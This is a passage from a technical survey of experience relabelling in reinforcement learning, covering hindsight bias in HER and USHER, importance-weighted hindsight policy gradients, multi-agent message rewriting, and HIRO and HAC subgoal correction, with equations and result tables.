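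They also proved that HER is unbiased if the agent can reach every goal from every starting state and the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. This helps explain why HER did so well on the simulated arm.

### USHER's correction

Schramm and colleagues worked out the size of the bias with Bayes' rule. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that HER will label a transition with g, judged before the outcome is known, and p(g | s′) the same probability once the agent has arrived in s′. Then

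p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(g | s′) / p(g | s, a).

The left-hand side is the distribution of next states among transitions labelled g, and p(s′ | s, a) is the true distribution. The full formula also conditions on the original goal and on the number of steps left in the episode, because both affect which labels are likely. In the example, p(g | s, a) is 0.4. The ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a success and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for a failure, which turns the true probabilities of 25% and 75% into 62.5% and 37.5%. In a deterministic environment only one s′ is possible, so the ratio is always 1.

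Weighting each transition by the inverse of this ratio corrects for it, but only if some failures have the label g. In the example, successes would get a weight of 0.4 and failures a weight of 2, which restores the true 25%. Now suppose the risky move takes the agent to a place x 25% of the time, but the agent is always trying to get somewhere else. HER will use x as a label only when the agent reaches x, so the buffer contains no failures with that label to weight.

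USHER therefore draws a fraction α of the substitute goals at random from all possible goals, and the rest from the trajectory as usual. The weight becomes

W = p(g | s, a) / [α p(g | s, a) + (1 − α) p(g | s′)].

The weight cannot exceed 1/α. Schramm and colleagues give α as 0.01 for learning values, though their appendix lists 0.1. At 0.01, a transition labelled x gets a weight of about 0.25 if it is a success and 100 if it is a failure.

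To limit the variance from such large weights, they clip each weight to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. They found that c ≈ 0.3 worked best, and that clipping added negligible bias in most environments once c was above 1. The worked example is consistent with the second finding. With c = 1, the weights of 0.4 and 2 become 0.5 and 2, and a value network would learn 0.29. With c = 0.3, they become 0.77 and 1.3, and the network would learn about 0.50, which removes only about a third of the error even though this setting performed best in the experiments.

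USHER has to learn the label probabilities as well. With T steps left, HER picks the very next state as the goal with probability 1/T, and otherwise picks a later one. This gives

p(g | s, a, T) = E[(1/T) · 1(s′ achieves g) + (1 − 1/T) · p(g | s′, a′, T − 1)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and a′ is the policy's next action. A second output of the value network learns this quantity (as a density when goals are continuous), much as Q-learning learns values.

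The value network also receives both the goal the agent was pursuing and the goal that determines the reward. Schramm and colleagues use this to show that when goals are continuous, such as positions on a table, the target for the original goal is unbiased even without weights. The agent has zero probability of landing exactly on its original goal, so the two goals match only when HER has kept the original. HER keeps it with probability 1/(k + 1) whatever the outcome, so the ratio is 1.

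In practice, a network's value estimate for the original goal depends partly on training with nearby goals, whose targets are biased. The amount of data also jumps where the two goals match, which makes the function hard for a network to fit. The learned value may therefore stay biased until the agent has collected an unacceptably large amount of data, so USHER corrects the targets for all goals.

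Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on several robots. One threw a ball from a moving base at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. Another drove past obstacles towards a goal and could take a faster but unreliable route.

| Test | Success with HER | Success with USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing robot, simulated | 55% | 75% |
| Driving robot, simulated | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Driving robot, physical, short route blocked | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

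On the throwing task, the two methods learned equally fast until HER's bias began to hurt its performance. When the short route was blocked, the driving robot trained with HER kept running into the obstacle, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and went around. This physical test is weak evidence because it had only ten trials per method and the robot just executed action sequences from the simulator. In another simulation, a car trained with HER ran red lights and one trained with USHER waited. On three deterministic robot-arm tasks, where there was no bias to correct, USHER matched HER, so the correction did not visibly reduce performance.

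USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Schramm and colleagues say this mattered little in their tests because simulation took most of the time. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. The throwing task violates this assumption because the wind is fixed for the whole episode but hidden from the robot. USHER underestimated its rewards there, though it still beat HER.

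### Other attempts to remove the bias

Blier and Ollivier avoid the problem by choosing goals independently of the outcome. In a continuous space the agent almost never hits such a goal, so they work out the effect of the reward mathematically instead of waiting for the agent to earn it. They shrink the goal region to a point while scaling up the reward, so that the expected reward stays finite. With a table of values q and a learning rate η, the resulting method, δ-DQN, makes two changes after each transition:

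q(s, a, goal achieved in s) increases by η,

q(s, a, g) increases by η [γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)].

Here g is a random goal drawn independently of the trajectory. Every visited state thus provides a reward for the goal it achieves, but the agent learns to reach distant goals from goals drawn without hindsight. In the risky example, successes and failures would count towards g in their true proportions.

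Blier and Ollivier's method has higher variance than HER. Its random goals are mostly irrelevant to the recorded states, so values spread slowly from a goal to the states that lead to it. The network also has to represent very high values near a goal and very low ones elsewhere. The method learned the task with the freezing action, on which HER failed. On the tasks HER learned, it was slower, and it failed completely on one of them, the robot arm's pushing task.

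Lanka and Wu (2018) also set out to correct hindsight bias in *ARCHER*, but by that they meant that the policy would probably not have chosen the recorded action if it had been pursuing the substitute goal. They multiply the original and relabelled rewards by different factors so that relabelled experience looks more rewarding. When rewards are −1 and 0, for example, they might double the original penalties and halve the relabelled ones.

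In two simulated tasks with a two-jointed arm, agents with these multipliers learned faster than with plain HER, and reversing the multipliers slowed them down. In some tests, plain HER eventually caught up. These results do not show that ARCHER corrects for luck. With rewards of 0 and 1, halving the original rewards and doubling the relabelled ones would raise the estimated value of the risky move from 0.625 to 1.06, further from the true 0.25.

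Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed a bias-corrected HER that uses importance sampling, but Schramm and colleagues think its derivation is wrong because it assumes that p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a), so that the goal reveals nothing about the next state. This is true of a goal the agent had before it moved, but not of one chosen from the outcome, which carries information about that outcome. In the example, the two sides of the equation are 62.5% and 25%.

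### Hindsight with importance weights

Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, are normally on-policy, so they can't simply swap one goal for another as HER does. Rauber, Ummadisingu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Environments with Hindsight Policy Gradients*, solved this by combining hindsight with importance weights. For an episode with original goal g₀, their estimate of the policy's gradient is

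Σ_g p(g) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, g) Σ_{j>t} [∏_{i<j} π(a_i | s_i, g) / π(a_i | s_i, g₀)] r(s_j, g).

The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, g) is the change in the network's parameters that makes the recorded action more likely under goal g. The estimate multiplies this term by the later rewards for g, each weighted by how likely the actions up to that point were under g compared with g₀. These are per-decision weights, but they compare the policy under two goals instead of at two points in time.

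The sum covers every possible goal, weighted by its normal probability p(g), so a failure counts as a zero in the average, whereas HER often leaves it out. The program can skip any goal that the episode did not reach, because its reward is zero. Rauber and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased even in random environments. Blier and Ollivier nevertheless list the method among those with a bias similar to HER's, which does not fit that proof.

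The unbiased version learned unstably in early tests, probably because of its variance. Rauber and colleagues therefore normalised the weights across the episodes in each batch, which adds some bias. They compared this version with an ordinary policy-gradient method, using batches of 16 episodes. The table shows the average return over the whole of training, so it rewards fast learning:

| Task | Without hindsight | With hindsight |
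|---|---|---|
| 16-bit puzzle | 0.00 | 7.39 |
| Grid with four rooms | 6.12 | 8.75 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.92 | 6.80 |
| Pushing with a robot arm | 4.42 | 13.15 |

In the last two tasks, the program used only three reached goals per episode to save computation. Rauber and colleagues suspect this is why hindsight did not help in Ms. Pac-Man.

In their comparison, deep Q-learning with HER did much better than hindsight policy gradients in the four rooms and in Ms. Pac-Man, but much worse at pushing and slightly worse on the 16-bit puzzle. HER learned nothing on the pushing task, but this version allowed only eight distinct actions, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a similar task with continuous movements. HER did well in the four rooms even though the environment replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, which should bias HER. A random step in that grid only delays the agent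 a little, whereas in the tests where HER failed, bad luck could make the goal unreachable.

### Choosing a task instead of a state

Many tasks involve more than reaching a state, and a robot may have to run fast while saving energy, or reach a point while staying away from an obstacle. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extends relabelling to such tasks by describing each one as a reward function with adjustable settings, such as the weight on energy use. It uses a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning to find the task that a trajectory suits best.

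For each new trajectory, the program samples candidate tasks, for example 100. Under each task, it calculates the return that the new trajectory and earlier trajectories would have earned. It then relabels the new trajectory with the task on which its return beats the largest share of the earlier ones. If several tasks tie, the program picks the one on which the new trajectory's return most exceeds the agent's expected return.

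Some tasks give higher returns than others whatever the agent does, so labelling each trajectory with the task that gives it the highest return would not work. If one task gave an extra point for every step, nearly every trajectory would be labelled with that task. A version that needs less computation skips the comparison with earlier trajectories and uses only the return minus the expected return.

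In one example, a point takes a curved path in a task with a goal and an obstacle. HER can move the goal to the end of the path, but has no way to decide where the obstacle should be. Li and colleagues' method places the obstacle inside the curve, where it makes the detour worthwhile. In all five simulated environments tested, agents trained with this method learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained without relabelling or with random tasks as labels. They also reached higher returns than agents trained with HER in the two environments with a goal position. However, the method still chooses a label based on how well the trajectory turned out, so it favours lucky trajectories for the same reason that HER does.

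### Goal relabelling in 2026

Matthews and colleagues note that HER is still the usual way to relabel goals when the reward records only success or failure. Newer methods often keep its relabelling step and change how the agent learns from the data. *GCHR* (2025), for instance, adds regularisation that constrains what the policy learns.

Some simpler methods drop rewards and train the policy to imitate its relabelled trajectories. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises this approach for ignoring the goal the agent missed. The robot in the corridor would learn that driving left leads to cell 1, but not that driving left was a mistake when its goal was cell 9. This objection applies less to HER because it also trains on the original goals.

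Matthews and colleagues' method uses each transition to learn about every goal, whether or not the agent reached that goal, so it avoids hindsight bias and does not need a substitute goal. They tested it on Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting that generates a new world for each episode. The goals are conditions such as carrying one piece of coal or standing next to a zombie, and one state can satisfy several of them.

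In the full game, with 512 goals, adding HER to a Q-learning agent improved its average success rate only slightly, while learning about all goals improved it substantially. In a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better. The all-goals network also did worse than ordinary agents on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which requires it to compute values for every goal at once instead of only for the one the agent is pursuing.

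Their best results came from training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the all-goals one. On the goal of collecting coal, the all-goals network learned a crude strategy early. This produced enough successes for the ordinary network to learn a much better strategy, which it had never done when trained alone.

The results were less clear when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The all-goals method beat HER in the smaller maze and roughly equalled it in the larger one. Updating the policy for every goal also cut training speed by about 70% in these tasks. The method needs a finite list of goals, so Matthews and colleagues had to divide the maze into a grid. They say this would not scale to goals with many dimensions.

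Instructions in ordinary language are also too varied to list, so the methods in two papers from July 2026 write a new instruction to fit what the agent did. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a robot's failed attempts at a task, and *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes the agent's whole route as well as where it ended up.

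## Rewriting the messages received from other agents

Hindsight experience replay fits a new goal to old behaviour, whereas Ahilan and Dayan's communication correction updates old messages to match what the sender would send now. The correction is the clearest case of rewriting stored experience under a current policy.

### How an old message misleads the listener

In Ahilan and Dayan's basic task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move, and a listener can move but doesn't know which landmark is the target. At every step the speaker sends a symbol, which becomes part of the listener's next observation. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the agents have to develop a code as they train, and the speaker may change it during training.

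Suppose there are two colours and two symbols. The speaker used to send A for red and B for blue, and now does the opposite. The correction changes one entry in an old transition:

| Field | As stored | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Colour the speaker saw | Red | Red |
| Symbol the listener received | A | B |
| Listener's move | To the red landmark | To the red landmark |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

If the listener trains on the stored message, it learns to go to red when it receives A, which now means blue. Rewriting the message as B corrects this, so the listener learns to go to red when it receives B. The reward is still valid because the red landmark was the target whatever the speaker sent.

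The size of the error depends on how much of the buffer is old. Suppose the two colours are equally common, the listener has tried both moves equally often, and 80% of the transitions date from the old code. The target was then red in 80% of the transitions containing A, so going to red after A appears to be worth 0.8 and going to blue 0.2, when the true values are 0 and 1. The listener will keep misreading A until more than half the buffer comes from the new code.

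Ahilan and Dayan mostly used MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG. Each agent has a value network, the critic, that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. The agent's policy receives only its own observation, so that the agent can later act alone. The problem remains even though the critic's input shows that the target was red, because the listener's policy receives only the symbol. Training moves the policy towards actions to which the critic gives a high value for each stored observation. For the old transition in the table, this makes the listener more likely to go to red after A.

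### How the correction works

When the program draws a transition from step t to train a listener, it does the following:

1. It takes the observation that the speaker had at step t.
2. It runs the speaker's current policy on that observation to get a new message.
3. It passes the message through a channel model, which gives the probability of each received message for each sent one.
4. It puts the result into the listener's observation at step t + 1.

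In symbols, with m for the sent message and c for the received one,

m̂_t ~ π_now(m | speaker's observation at t),

ĉ_{t+1} ~ p(c | m̂_t).

The program leaves the physical observations, physical actions and rewards unchanged. The listener's observation at step t also contains a message, so the program fetches the previous step from the buffer and rewrites that message too. It rewrites messages only in the sampled batch, so each one reflects the speaker's policy at the time of the update.

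Each agent needs its own rewritten copy of the transition, because a message is an action for the agent that sends it but part of the environment for the agent that receives it. A speaker needs examples of both A and B to learn which works better, including messages it would no longer choose. If the program replaced all of them with current choices, the speaker could learn only about the code it already uses. The speaker's copy therefore keeps the message it sent, including in the listener's next observation, while the program rewrites everyone else's messages.

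To save time, the program rewrites every message once, then copies the result for each agent and restores that agent's own original message in its copy. Ahilan and Dayan found that this added little computation.

They chose rewriting over reweighting to avoid the variance of importance weights and the bias of truncated ones. Suppose the speaker in the example sends the wrong symbol 5% of the time, both before and after the change of code. Most old transitions then have a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, while the rare ones in which the speaker sent the wrong symbol have a weight of 19. The mean squared weight is about 18, so 1,000 reweighted transitions are equivalent to about 55 fresh ones, whereas all 1,000 count in full if they are rewritten.

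### Chains of speakers

A speaker may also be a listener, as when speaker 1 sends messages to speaker 2, which passes the information on. Suppose speaker 1 swaps its symbols and speaker 2 learns the new meanings. A transition stored before the swap still has the old symbol in speaker 2's observation. If the program runs speaker 2's current policy on that observation, speaker 2 misreads the symbol and passes on the wrong colour.

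Ahilan and Dayan call this simple version the first-step correction. Their ordered correction avoids the error by starting k steps earlier and working forwards. At each step, the program generates new messages, puts them into the receivers' next observations, and uses those observations to generate the next messages.

A message takes one step to cross each link. In a chain of three speakers and a listener, the listener has at step t the message that the last speaker sent at t − 1. That message depended on what the middle speaker sent at t − 2, which depended on what the first speaker sent at t − 3. The program therefore needs k = 3. In general, k is the number of links in the longest path through the network.

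This correction is exact if the network has no loops, because the first speaker's message depends only on what it saw in the world. "Exact" means that the messages follow the distribution the current speakers would produce in the recorded situations, though those situations still come from old behaviour.

If two agents answer each other, every message depends on an earlier one. Relabelling that starts k steps back therefore leaves an old message in the first observation. The relabelled messages are then approximate, though probably closer than the original record to what the agents would send now. They can be made exact by starting at the beginning of the episode, before anyone has sent a message. Ahilan and Dayan did not test networks with loops.

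### Experiments

Ahilan and Dayan ran all their experiments in small simulated worlds, with 25-step episodes and 20 random seeds per method. They report the results mainly as learning curves.

The first task had one speaker, one listener and five coloured landmarks, and the reward increased as the listener got closer to the target. MADDPG alone typically learned to reach only four of the five targets reliably. With the correction, agents reached all five more often. The correction also helped MAAC, a similar algorithm whose critic learns which agents to pay attention to. Both versions of MAAC made the same number of critic updates, so extra training does not explain that gain.

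Individual runs with the correction often jumped from four targets to five. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the speaker sometimes finds a better message by chance, and that the correction lets the listener adapt before the speaker abandons that message.

The fingerprint brought no improvement in Ahilan and Dayan's experiments, but only the critic received it, so the listener's policy still had no way to distinguish an old message A from a new one. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the network that received the fingerprint also chose the actions.

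The comparison with plain MADDPG has a weakness too. The buffer could hold 10 million transitions, but a typical run lasted only about a million steps, so the agents never discarded anything and were still replaying messages from the first episodes at the end of training. A smaller buffer might have narrowed the gap, but Ahilan and Dayan do not report testing one.

In another version of the task, the channel lost 25% of messages and the listener received zeros instead. The correction still helped when its channel model also dropped 25% of the rewritten messages. When the model assumed a perfect channel, the agents learned faster at first but ended up about level with plain MADDPG, so an inaccurate channel model can cancel most of the benefit.

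The chain task had four colours and three speakers, and each speaker knew one colour that was not the target. The first speaker had to pass on its colour, the middle one had to combine this with its own, and the last had to tell the listener which colour remained. Plain MADDPG learned slowly and performed poorly. The first-step correction did not improve on this significantly, while the ordered correction learned much faster and reached a higher final reward.

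Ahilan and Dayan then used policies trained for 30,000 episodes to rewrite messages from the start of training. With the ordered correction, the correlations between the speakers' messages matched those in fresh data. The first-step correction reproduced only part of this pattern of correlations.

Ahilan and Dayan also tested a competitive task, in which two allies, a speaker and a listener, share a secret key and try to communicate without an adversary decoding the message. The allies earned more when they used the correction, and less when the adversary used it. However, they did not learn to encrypt their messages with the key. Instead, they misled the adversary by changing their messages faster than it could adapt. Their reward exceeded 0.5, the average they could have earned against an adversary that guessed at random, and they still did well without the key. The correction therefore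 helped the allies adapt to an opponent, although the task was meant to test encryption.

In the last task, the speaker had to reach its own landmark while guiding two listeners to theirs. The correction again improved performance substantially, even though it did not change the speaker's recorded movements.

### Limits of the method

To rewrite a message, the program needs the sender's policy and stored observation. It has both when it trains a whole team, and it also had the opponent's in the competitive task, though a real opponent would not provide them.

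The experiments also assume that messages carry no penalty. If longer messages are penalised more, the stored reward includes the penalty for the old message, so the program has to recompute the reward. This is easy if the penalty function is known.

All the policies were memoryless, so one stored observation was enough to generate a new message. A recurrent speaker also relies on memory of earlier steps, which the program would have to rebuild by running the current speaker through the earlier part of the episode.

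A harder problem arises when a speaker uses a message to announce a physical action. Suppose it says "left" or "right" one step before it moves, chooses each direction half the time, and always does what it said. In a stored episode, it said "left" and went left. The current policy, run on the same observation, will say "right" half the time, but the recorded move will still be to the left. In the rewritten data, the announcement matches the move only half the time, so the listener learns to ignore it.

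Ahilan and Dayan suggest choosing the new message in light of the recorded action. By Bayes' rule, the program would draw it with probability

p_now(m | o, a) ∝ p_now(m | o) · p_now(a | o, m),

where o is the speaker's observation and a its later move. In the example, this always gives "left". They did not test the idea.

Other agents' physical actions also remain stale. A central critic can allow for this because it sees the recorded actions, but an agent that learns without seeing its partners' actions cannot. Ahilan and Dayan note that importance weights may still be useful here.

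### Later work on other agents' behaviour

Ahilan and Dayan presented the correction at ICLR in 2021, and it appears to have no published replication or direct extension. Newer discussions of stale multi-agent data tend to mention other remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fingerprints, and *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions fingerprints and importance weights.

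Keddouri and colleagues studied a stale field that would be easy to rewrite. In their system, a language model turns an operator's instructions into weights w for an extra reward,

F = γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s),

where φ(s) lists five features of the state, such as how well the team covers its landmarks. The buffer stores the total reward, so old transitions keep the old weights. When the language model revised the weights during training, success on a landmark task fell to 15.2%, compared with 74.4% without the extra reward. Smoothing the changes raised it to 86.7%. A program could instead recompute F from the stored states and the current weights. This would make the buffer consistent, but the agents would still be learning a changing objective.

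Some methods replace other agents' recorded actions when estimating values. Even Ahilan and Dayan's uncorrected baseline updates a policy by giving the critic actions from every agent's current policy instead of the recorded ones, a change that Iqbal and Sha introduced in 2019. This does not make the record inconsistent, because the program never pairs the new actions with a recorded outcome, and the critic must estimate what they would lead to.

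Those estimates can be badly wrong if the agents cannot collect more data. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, therefore rewrite only some of the actions. They use the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ contains the next actions of all n agents. The program draws k of these actions from the current policies and takes the other n − k from the dataset. A small k keeps the combination close to recorded behaviour, but the target then describes a team that is partly out of date.

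Their bound on the value error contains the term

4γ/(1 − γ)² · k · d,

where d is the average distance between an agent's current and old policies. The error bound thus grows in proportion to the number of agents replaced, although coordination in the old data adds a constant. The bound is too loose to predict the size of the error. At γ = 0.99 the factor before k is 39,600, while no value can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1.

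Jin and Montana average over all values of k, giving less weight to those on which ten value networks disagree. Their method had the highest score on 10 of 16 datasets, including all eight from random policies or the replay buffers of partly trained agents. It was not the best on any of the four expert datasets, where the agents' actions may be closely coordinated.

A follow-up, *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026), trains a small network to choose k, the number of agents whose actions are replaced, for each state. On one navigation dataset this scored 95.4, compared with 58.2 for always replacing one agent's action and 52.2 for replacing all of them. The two lower scores are identical to those of separate algorithms in the 2025 paper, so other differences may also contribute to the gap. On a StarCraft map the win rates were 51%, 43% and 40%, in the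 same order, which are too close to separate given the variation between runs.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to work with partners they have never met, who will not know any private code. The agent therefore interprets its history as if everyone had followed a fixed base policy π₀, whatever they really did. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to communication. The program samples a possible past that fits the agent's observations under π₀, simulates the next steps with the partners' newer policy, and learns from the simulated rewards. Off-belief learning prevents the agent from relying on private codes, whereas Ahilan and Dayan update old messages so that the listener can learn its partner's current code.

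Agents can also train on whole interactions generated by a learned model. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) uses this approach for agents limited to a fixed dataset, which probably has no examples of their current policies acting together. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) describes communicating agents trained on rollouts from a model that takes teammates' messages as input. Unlike the communication correction, these methods can show how partners would respond physically to a new message, but they depend on the model's accuracy.

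Stale messages also affect teams of language models that take turns adding to a shared text. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, consider teams that update one model at a time using conversations recorded before the first update. By the time the program reaches the fifth model, the other four have changed. If δ limits how far each update can move a model's messages, the penalty in their guarantee is proportional to

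√δ · n(n + 1)/2

for n models, compared with √δ · n if the program collects new conversations after every update. For five models, this is 15√δ against 5√δ. Xie and colleagues collect new conversations and report an average improvement of 7.1% over their baselines.

Rewriting would save little in this setting. Agents write each message in response to all the earlier ones, so correcting the messages in order from the start would regenerate the whole conversation and keep only the original prompt.

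## Rewriting the commands given to a lower-level controller

The communication correction updates the receiver's records after the sender has changed. In an agent with two levels of control, the sender's records go out of date instead, because the upper policy sends commands to a lower-level controller, and what each command does changes as the controller learns.

### How a command goes out of date

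Researchers call this arrangement hierarchical reinforcement learning. Every c steps, the upper policy issues a command, which many papers call a subgoal. The controller chooses a motor action at each step to carry it out. If c is 10, the upper policy makes only 50 decisions in an episode of 500 steps. Each of the upper policy's transitions covers c steps and records the starting state, the command, the total reward and the final state.

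Suppose a robot moves along a line, so that s′ = s + a. A command g gives the distance to travel over the next two steps. At first the controller covers half the remaining distance at each step, so a = 0.5g. Starting from 0 with a command of 4, the robot moves 2, then 1, and ends at 3. After more training, the controller covers 80% of the remaining distance at each step. The same command now moves the robot 3.2, then 0.64, and it ends at 3.84.

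The buffer still holds the old result. An upper policy that learned from it would choose commands as if the robot covered three quarters of any commanded distance. To move the robot to 4, it would issue a command of 5.33, and the new controller would take the robot to 5.12.

The controller's own transitions don't have this problem. They record motor actions, and a motor action still has the effect it had before.

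### HIRO's correction

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which replaces the stored command with one that would make the current controller likely to take the recorded actions. The states, actions and rewards stay the same, so the record still describes something that happened.

In HIRO, a command is a desired change in the state, so it has to shrink as the agent gets closer. The goal-transition rule does this:

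g_{t+1} = g_t − (s_{t+1} − s_t).

If the robot is commanded to move 4 and moves 2, the remaining command is 2, and the destination stays the same. The controller's reward at each step is minus the distance left.

To score a candidate command g̃, the program feeds the stored states to the current controller and compares its actions with the recorded ones:

log-probability = −½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖² + constant.

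Here μ(s, g) is the action the controller would choose without exploration noise, and the goal-transition rule supplies the later g̃_i. The formula follows from treating the noise as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Smaller squared errors mean the current controller would be more likely to take those actions.

The program can't score every possible command, so it tries ten:

- the original command
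- the change in state that the agent actually achieved, s_{t+c} − s_t
- eight random commands from a Gaussian centred on that achieved change

The standard deviation of the Gaussian is a quarter of the allowed range, so it is 5 for a horizontal position command between −10 and 10. The program clips any draw outside the range.

In the example, suppose that one of the random draws is 2.5. Three of the candidates then score as follows:

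| Command | New controller's actions at the stored states 0 and 2 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 3.2 and 1.6 | 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.80 |
| 3 (achieved change) | 2.4 and 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |
| 2.5 (random draw) | 2.0 and 0.4 | 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 |

HIRO chooses 3, so the record now shows a command of 3 leading to state 3. With that command, the new controller would actually end at 2.88, so the error in the record has fallen from 0.84 to 0.12. Testing more candidates would not remove the remaining error, because the controller needs a command of 2.5 to reproduce the first recorded action and 3.25 to reproduce the second. The best compromise, 2.875, still has a squared error of 0.18.

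HIRO also departs from the general scheme for rewriting. That scheme would draw the new command at random, with a probability that depends on how likely the upper policy is to issue it and how likely the controller then is to take the recorded actions. Ahilan and Dayan suggested the same rule for messages that announce an action. HIRO leaves out the first factor and uses whichever of its ten candidates makes the recorded actions most likely. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, add that HIRO has to repeat this search after every update to the controller, and that the random candidates make the labels noisy.

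### Other ways to correct the same record

In an appendix, Nachum and colleagues describe several other corrections that they tried. All of them try to give the upper policy a better estimate of

y = E_now[R + γ max Q(s_{t+c}, g)],

where R is the total reward over the c steps and the average assumes that the current controller carries out the command. They would change the example as follows:

| Correction | Command | Final state | Weight on the target |
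|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Importance weight | 4 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Command with a weight near 1 | Depends on the search | 3 | 1 |
| Model of the final state | 4 | About 4 | 1 |
| Model of the command | About 3 | 3 | 1 |
| HIRO | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Direct importance weighting estimates the value of the original command by multiplying the target by w, the importance weight of the recorded motor actions under that command. With exploration noise of standard deviation 1, the example has a weight of e^(−1.80/2), or 0.41. This estimate is unbiased, but Nachum and colleagues found that it had very high variance and did not work well. For example, the motor actions of their simulated ant range from −30 to 30, with noise of standard deviation 1. If training moved one motor's output by 1 unit at each of ten steps, the mean squared weight would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

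The next method looks for a new command that brings this weight close to 1, by minimising either (1 − w)² or (log w)², and then leaves the weight out. The estimate is still biased, because there may be no command that makes the weight exactly 1. If the program uses the candidate command for both the current and the old controller's probabilities, as the paper's formula does, a command also gets a weight of 1 when both controllers were equally unlikely to take the recorded actions under it. In the example, a command of about 1.1 gets this weight, although its squared error is 4.19 under either controller and HIRO's score would reject it.

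The model-based corrections predict either the final state from the command or the command from the final state. Learning such a model is often as hard as building a fully model-based agent, so Nachum and colleagues assumed that the controller roughly carries out its commands. One version replaces the final state with s_t + g_t plus noise. In the example, this estimate is close to the true value of 3.84, but the stored reward still comes from the old journey to 3, so it may not match the new final state. The other version replaces the command with the achieved change plus noise, which keeps the outcome and the reward consistent.

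Nachum and colleagues preferred HIRO's search because it worked better than all of these alternatives in preliminary experiments. They don't give a theoretical reason, and HIRO's estimate is also biased.

### Results with a simulated ant

The main experiments used a simulated four-legged ant. In Ant Gather, its reward was +1 for each apple it collected and −1 for each bomb. In Ant Maze, it had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it had to go around a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would push the block into the ant's path. In Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a chasm and walk over the block to get across.

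The table shows the best policy's scores from 10 million steps of training, averaged over ten runs. Scores are net apples for Ant Gather and success rates for the other tasks. SNN4HRL is an earlier method that trains a set of movement skills and then freezes them.

| Task | HIRO | Achieved change plus noise as the command | SNN4HRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 3.02 | 0.41 | 1.92 |
| Ant Maze | 99% | 0% | 0% |
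| Ant Push | 92% | 56% | 2% |
| Ant Fall | 66% | 1% | 0% |

HIRO's lead over SNN4HRL on Ant Gather is uncertain because HIRO's score has a standard error of 1.49. The differences on the other tasks are much clearer.

The middle column comes from a version of HIRO that copies part of an older method, FeUdal Networks. It always replaces the command with a random one close to the achieved change, regardless of what the current controller would do. Its poor results suggest that the search over candidates matters, although the added noise may also have hurt performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a simplified version of HIRO that also leaves out the search and uses the achieved change itself as the new command.

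Nachum and colleagues removed parts of HIRO to see what each contributed. Without any correction, the agent did quite well on the easier tasks, and the correction helped significantly only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. On Ant Maze, keeping the stale commands therefore did less harm than using the noisy replacements in the table.

In another version, Nachum and colleagues trained the controller for 2 million steps on random commands, froze it, and then trained only the upper policy. This version needed no correction because old commands stay valid when the controller doesn't change. It beat HIRO on Ant Gather, which led them to conclude that their correction was still imperfect. But it did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the controller had to keep learning as the ant reached new parts of the environment. Training the two levels separately remains common, according to *Exploiting Local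 Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026).

They also tried relabelling the controller's own transitions with random goals. This sped up learning at first, but performance soon levelled off. They suspect that the controller was training on almost every conceivable goal instead of the ones the upper policy would give it. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on the tasks.

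### Assuming that the controller is perfect

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced a different correction at about the same time. Its method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), replaces a missed command with the state the agent reached. In the example, the new command is "go to 3".

HIRO happened to choose the same command, but the two methods differ even when the controller has not changed since the experience was recorded. Suppose it still covers half the remaining distance at each step. HIRO would keep the command of 4, because that command would produce exactly the recorded actions. HAC would still change it to 3, although a command of 3 would take this controller only to 2.25. HAC's records describe a perfect controller that always reaches the commanded position, and the real controller is supposed to learn to do so during training.

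HAC's labels have the advantage of never going out of date. Gürtler and colleagues proved that the outcome of a relabelled command has the same distribution throughout training, as long as commands specify the full state. The upper policy can therefore start learning before the controller performs well, whereas HIRO's upper policy may have to wait until it does. HAC also needs only one relabelling per transition.

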